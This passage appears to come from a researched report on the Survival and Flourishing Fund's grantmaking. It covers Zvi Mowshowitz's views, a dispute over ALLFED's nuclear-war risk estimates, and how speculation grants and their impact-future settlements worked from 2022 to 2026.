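He objected most strongly to projects whose main product was money or influence for people like their founders. The Recommenders turned down two applicants that wanted to persuade company founders or heirs to give away their wealth. He thought they did so because the expected return was poor, not because they shared his distaste. Other Recommenders had viewed this kind of work more favorably six months earlier, when SFF recommended $291,000 for Generation Pledge, which asks heirs to commit part of their inheritance to charity.

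A commenter defended the general strategy, arguing that many entrepreneurs make money first because nobody will listen to them or fund them until they have some. Elon Musk, the commenter said, might not have found backers for SpaceX without his earlier companies. Mowshowitz answered that people able to found a company would usually do more good by building something useful than by entering the charity world. He also thought pursuing money and power changes people, so that those who succeed no longer want what they set out to achieve.

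Another commenter applied the same argument to Lightcone, which offered offices, meals and practical help to people working on AI safety, and asked whether this was also building and funding a community of people like oneself. Mowshowitz had partly conceded the point in his post. He admired the plan, but admitted that it would improve life for a class of people he more or less belonged to, and told readers not to treat him as an objective source.

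### The dispute over ALLFED's numbers

ALLFED, a group planning how to feed people after a nuclear war, received $140,000 in late 2019, $175,000 in early 2021 and $979,000 later that year. Before the largest grant, the Recommenders debated whether ALLFED could expand, whether its ideas would work, and whether academics should take over the field it had founded. Some wanted to reward it for founding the field. The hardest question was whether they could trust ALLFED's estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

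A commenter on Mowshowitz's post showed why it is wrong to average a range of yearly estimates and apply the result to every year to come. Suppose the yearly risk is either 20 per cent or 1 per cent, and both are equally likely. The average is 10.5 per cent, and applying it for ten years gives a 67 per cent chance of war:

1 − (1 − 0.105)^10 ≈ 0.67

The correct method works out the ten-year risk for each possibility and then averages the results:

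½ × (1 − 0.8^10) + ½ × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 0.49

(The commenter gave 0.45 because of a misplaced bracket.) The answer is lower because each peaceful year is evidence for the smaller risk. After ten years without a war, the probability that the yearly risk is 20 per cent falls from 50 to about 11 per cent, and the best estimate of the risk for the following year is about 3 per cent.

ALLFED replied that its main source already accounted for the lack of a nuclear war. That source was a fault tree, a model that multiplies the probabilities of each step towards disaster, in this case a false alarm leading the United States or Russia to launch. For steps that had never happened, the model started by treating every probability as equally likely and then updated on the record. This method gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) for a step that has had *n* chances to occur and never has. ALLFED argued that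 reducing the estimate further for the years of peace would count the same evidence twice.

This was a good answer to a slightly different criticism. The commenter's point was that the estimate should fall in future years for as long as peace continues, however carefully the modellers had used the past. ALLFED had a stronger argument that the error made little practical difference. Its model left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, and ALLFED said its conclusion would be overturned only if three to five of the most important inputs were given pessimistic values at once.

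Mowshowitz, whose own figures had also favoured the grant, was lenient about the mistake. He argued that funders in effective altruism reward whoever produces the largest estimate of impact, and he expected to find equally bad errors in the work of much better-known organisations. Several Recommenders cared less about the mistake than about ALLFED's failure to fix it when someone pointed it out. That worry is fair, because ALLFED's case for funding rests on its own calculations.

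After the long phone conversations with Mowshowitz, ALLFED's founder, David Denkenberger, fixed the problem. ALLFED updated the fault tree's result to account for the peaceful years since its data ended, and made the yearly risk decline over time. To avoid overclaiming, it added nothing for deliberate war or for China. It still found that preparing emergency food supplies compared well with work on AI safety. Mowshowitz was satisfied with the correction and with Denkenberger's good faith. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, he called ALLFED the best long-term way he knew to reduce the danger from nuclear war.

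## How speculation grants worked

SFF ran two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, and each took months. For the first round of 2022, applications closed on 28 February and SFF planned to pay out by the end of June. Speculation grants were meant to help charities that needed money sooner or whose opportunities came up just after the deadline. One person, called a Speculator, could approve money in as little as a week, and the decision would be judged in the next round of the S-process.

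### A launch in January 2022

The programme began just after the period this report covers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* dates the selection of about 20 Speculators to 2022. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) wrote in a blog post on 20 January, *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, that Tallinn had invited him to join the "new" programme. The Fund's calendar of rounds, *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, mentions no speculation grants in its entries for 2021. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, recalls that they were not part of the process in 2021, when he was a Recommender.

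The programme already had members, budgets and an application form by 20 January, so Critch and Habryka probably started designing it in late 2021. SFF does not say when the design work began.

Tallinn supplied the Speculators with about $4 million to start, an average of $200,000 each. Aaronson and Mowshowitz each had exactly $200,000.

### From request to settlement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* set out the first terms. Applicants who wanted fast funding had to apply by 21 February, a week before the main deadline. Each Speculator could give up to $200,000 to a request they approved. SFF expected to make most decisions by 7 March and most payments by 7 April, nearly three months before the round was due to finish.

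The applicant still had to complete the full application. "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less," as the Survival and Flourishing Fund puts it. The next round then evaluated the organisation in the usual way, and SFF subtracted the speculation grant from the result. If an organisation had already received *Y* dollars and the round recommended a total of *Z*, SFF recommended a further payment of:

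max(0, *Z* − *Y*)

The organisation therefore received whichever sum was larger. It never had to return a speculation grant, but a poor evaluation could hurt its reputation and the Speculator's.

SFF tracks each Speculator's record with a bookkeeping entry called an impact future, named after the financial contracts that settle at a later date. In SFF's example, a Speculator named Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute. SFF reduces her budget to $150,000, notes that it must subtract $50,000 from Tallinn's next grant to the institute, and records an impact future in Alice's name. After the next round, the impact future settles and SFF adds its value to her budget, but Alice never receives any money herself.

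The calculation uses these quantities:

- The *first-dollar value* of a grant is what its dollars are worth compared with the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round, which counts as $1. The Recommenders' marginal value functions supply the figures. If Alice is a Recommender, SFF leaves out her numbers.
- The *total first-dollar value* is the sum of these values for all the speculation grants that the round is judging.
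- The *settlement budget* is the amount that Tallinn decides to return to the Speculators as a group.
- The *multiplier* is the settlement budget divided by the total first-dollar value.
- The *settlement value* of a grant is its first-dollar value times the multiplier.

Suppose the round finds that Alice's $50,000 was worth $33,000 in first dollars, and Tallinn's settlement budget makes the multiplier 3. Her impact future settles at $99,000, and her new budget is:

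$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

At this multiplier, a grant pays for itself if its average dollar is worth at least a third as much as the best dollar in the round. The programme as a whole grows if Tallinn's settlement budget exceeds the total of the grants being evaluated, and shrinks if it is smaller.

This description dates from February 2025, and SFF warns that the details may change. The rule about subtracting grants already applied in the first half of 2022, but the first settlements may have used a different formula.

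### Guessing what the next round will like

A Speculator who wants a bigger budget has to predict what the Recommenders will value. This rewards people who spot good organisations early, but also people who share the Recommenders' tastes. Speculators approve grants before they know who the next Recommenders will be, so they can't tailor their choices to particular people, and their safest guess is that the next group will like what earlier groups liked.

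From the start, Mowshowitz felt pressure to make speculation grants that others would support. In early 2022 he told charities that if he did not expect others to agree with him, he needed a stronger case for a speculation grant than for funding in a round. He was interested in paying for places where people could live and work together, but thought such a grant would be hard to justify because others in the round would probably rate it poorly.

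The formula also gives Speculators a reason to make small grants. Suppose the value of each additional dollar to a charity falls in a straight line from $1 for the first dollar to nothing at $200,000. A $50,000 grant is then worth $43,750, or about 88 cents per dollar granted, while a $200,000 grant is worth $100,000, or 50 cents per dollar. A Speculator who cares about the budget should spread it across many promising applicants, even if one of them could use the whole amount well.

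Speculators also compete for a single settlement budget, which is divided in proportion to their grants' first-dollar values, so Alice gets less if her colleagues choose better. She gets as much for backing a favourite that the round would have funded anyway as for finding an equally good charity that nobody else had noticed. Nadia Asparouhova (2023), who studied programmes of this kind in *Early stage funding markets for science*, noted that each funder has its own idea of a good grant. One alternative she suggested was to judge people by how far their choices extended a funder's reach beyond its existing networks, which SFF's formula does not measure.

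The S-process is also a limited test of whether a grant worked. In the first half of 2022, an organisation might receive its speculation grant in April and its final evaluation by June, before it had much to show for the money. The settlement therefore measured agreement between the Speculator and a later group of advisers more than the grant's results.

A commenter on *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, a late-2022 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a more serious objection. If an impact future can't settle below zero, a Speculator loses no more on a disastrous grant than on a useless one. The best way to increase their budget may then be to fund a risky project that will probably do harm overall but has, say, a 10 per cent chance of looking far better than every other speculation grant in the round. This is especially so if other Speculators avoid the project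 and leave one person to collect most of the settlement.

The objection holds under the published formula because SFF counts the best dollar in the round as $1, so a spectacular winner would shrink the value of everyone else's grants and take most of the money. But this could only happen if Recommenders entered numbers that were very far apart, and Mowshowitz had seen nobody do so in 2021. Concern for their reputation and for the mission should also restrain Speculators, though the formula includes neither.

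### Aaronson's $200,000

Speculators could also ignore the incentive and spend their budgets as they liked. Aaronson gave his readers a week to suggest charities in a comment or an email, which could be as short as one paragraph. If he liked a suggestion, he would promise the charity part of his budget, provided that it then applied to SFF and no other Speculator funded it first. SFF's rules limited him to registered charities in the United States or Britain, with rare exceptions.

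He didn't plan to focus on AI risk, because others at SFF already covered it well. The first area on his list was advanced mathematics and science teaching for school pupils. In his own statement of priorities, Tallinn listed education among the causes he would probably not fund.

In *Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant WINNERS!* (2022), Aaronson reported receiving more than twenty pitches. In September, Aaronson recalled dividing the whole budget among nine programmes in mathematics and science. SFF's list of speculation grants includes eight matching grants, totalling $190,000. One gave $30,000 to the Maine School of Science and Mathematics, a state boarding school with about 130 students. A former student had recommended the school in a comment on Aaronson's post, mentioning that it was delighted to have beaten a $12,000 fundraising target.

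The S-process's published recommendations for the first half of 2022 include only three of the eight programmes, at $5,000 each. Aaronson had given those three a total of $70,000. The programmes kept the money, but his choices probably did little to rebuild his budget.

### The first grants

SFF's early list of speculation grants has 24 entries, worth $1.7 million, for 20 organisations. The Language Model Safety Fund received the most, with grants of $150,000 and $190,000. Roman Yampolskiy's research group at the University of Louisville, which studies AI safety and computer security, received $100,000. Together with $50,000 for the Topos Institute, these grants bring AI safety's share of the money to 29 per cent, about the same as in SFF's main 2021 rounds on the narrow count.

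The largest grant was $250,000 to an organisation called Silent Cry. This exceeded a single Speculator's starting budget, so either several Speculators contributed or the grant came after budgets had grown. SFF warned that individuals had chosen the speculation grants, which might not match the fund's long-term vision.

Nine of the organisations also appear in the results that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) published for the first half of the year, so the Speculators' decisions can be compared with those made in the round.

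| Organisation | Speculation grant | Round's recommendation | Further payment due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Model Safety Fund | $340,000 | $582,000 | $242,000 |
| Convergent Research | $100,000 | $389,000 | $289,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $80,000 | $15,000 | none |
| 1Day Sooner | $75,000 | $500,000 | $425,000 |
| Topos Institute | $50,000 | $397,000 | $347,000 |
| AddisCoder | $30,000 | $5,000 | none |
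| Maine School of Science and Mathematics | $30,000 | $5,000 | none |
| Cave Exploration Society | $20,000 | $5,000 | none |
| MISE Foundation, Ghana | $10,000 | $5,000 | none |

These speculation grants add up to $735,000. The round would have recommended $600,000 of that anyway, so the programme mostly paid these organisations sooner and cost Tallinn only $135,000 extra. The sample is biased in the Speculators' favour, however, because it excludes any organisation that received a speculation grant and then nothing from the round. Readers can also infer little from it about the settlements, because these depended on how valuable the Recommenders thought each dollar was, and SFF did not publish those values with the results.

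### From fast money to entry ticket

By late 2022 the Speculators' combined budget had risen from about $4 million to about $10 million, still shared among some 20 people. The increase was partly a response to the collapse that November of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed the Future Fund, another large donor to work on humanity's long-term prospects. Organisations that had relied on the Future Fund needed money, so Tallinn doubled the Speculators' budgets. Because SFF subtracts speculation grants from later recommendations, much of the increase brought forward money that recipients might have received in the next round.

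In 2023 Habryka let Speculators spend their balances on applicants to Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme he ran for people who needed quick decisions. By February 2025 SFF had about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million. The 18 who agreed to be named included Critch, Habryka, Mowshowitz and Yampolskiy, whose group had received one of the early grants. SFF's description includes no rule about approving money for friends or colleagues. Asparouhova heard similar worries about other programmes, but thought people chosen for their reputations had good reason to behave well. She suggested publishing the grants as a further check.

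The biggest change came with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), which made speculation grants, originally a programme for urgent cases, the usual way into the S-process. Applicants now needed a speculation grant to be eligible for the main round, and the threshold was $10,000, according to Mowshowitz. Speculators had about two weeks after the deadline to approve one. Recommenders could still consider other applications but did not have to.

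SFF has not published a study of what speculation grants achieved. Mowshowitz, a Recommender in the 2024 round and also a Speculator, called the new requirement a strong quality filter and one reason the applications were better than in 2021. He and his colleagues had well over 100 charities to assess and needed some way to shorten the list. But at settlement, Speculators are scored only on the grants they make. If they all overlook a good applicant, the Recommenders will probably never evaluate it, and no Speculator's budget will be reduced as a result.

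By mid-2026, Habryka had become critical of SFF and was planning a rival platform. In a conversation published by Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects, Habryka complained that the form still asked applicants why they needed money quickly, although everyone now had to request a speculation grant. Chen agreed that the application was very complicated but said the grants arrived fairly fast.

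Habryka complained mainly that SFF had just blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations. He said about 25 groups had expected the money and now faced a delay, and he guessed that $3 million to $10 million was at stake. SFF's published terms allow this because a Speculator's approval is a suggestion that SFF may decline.
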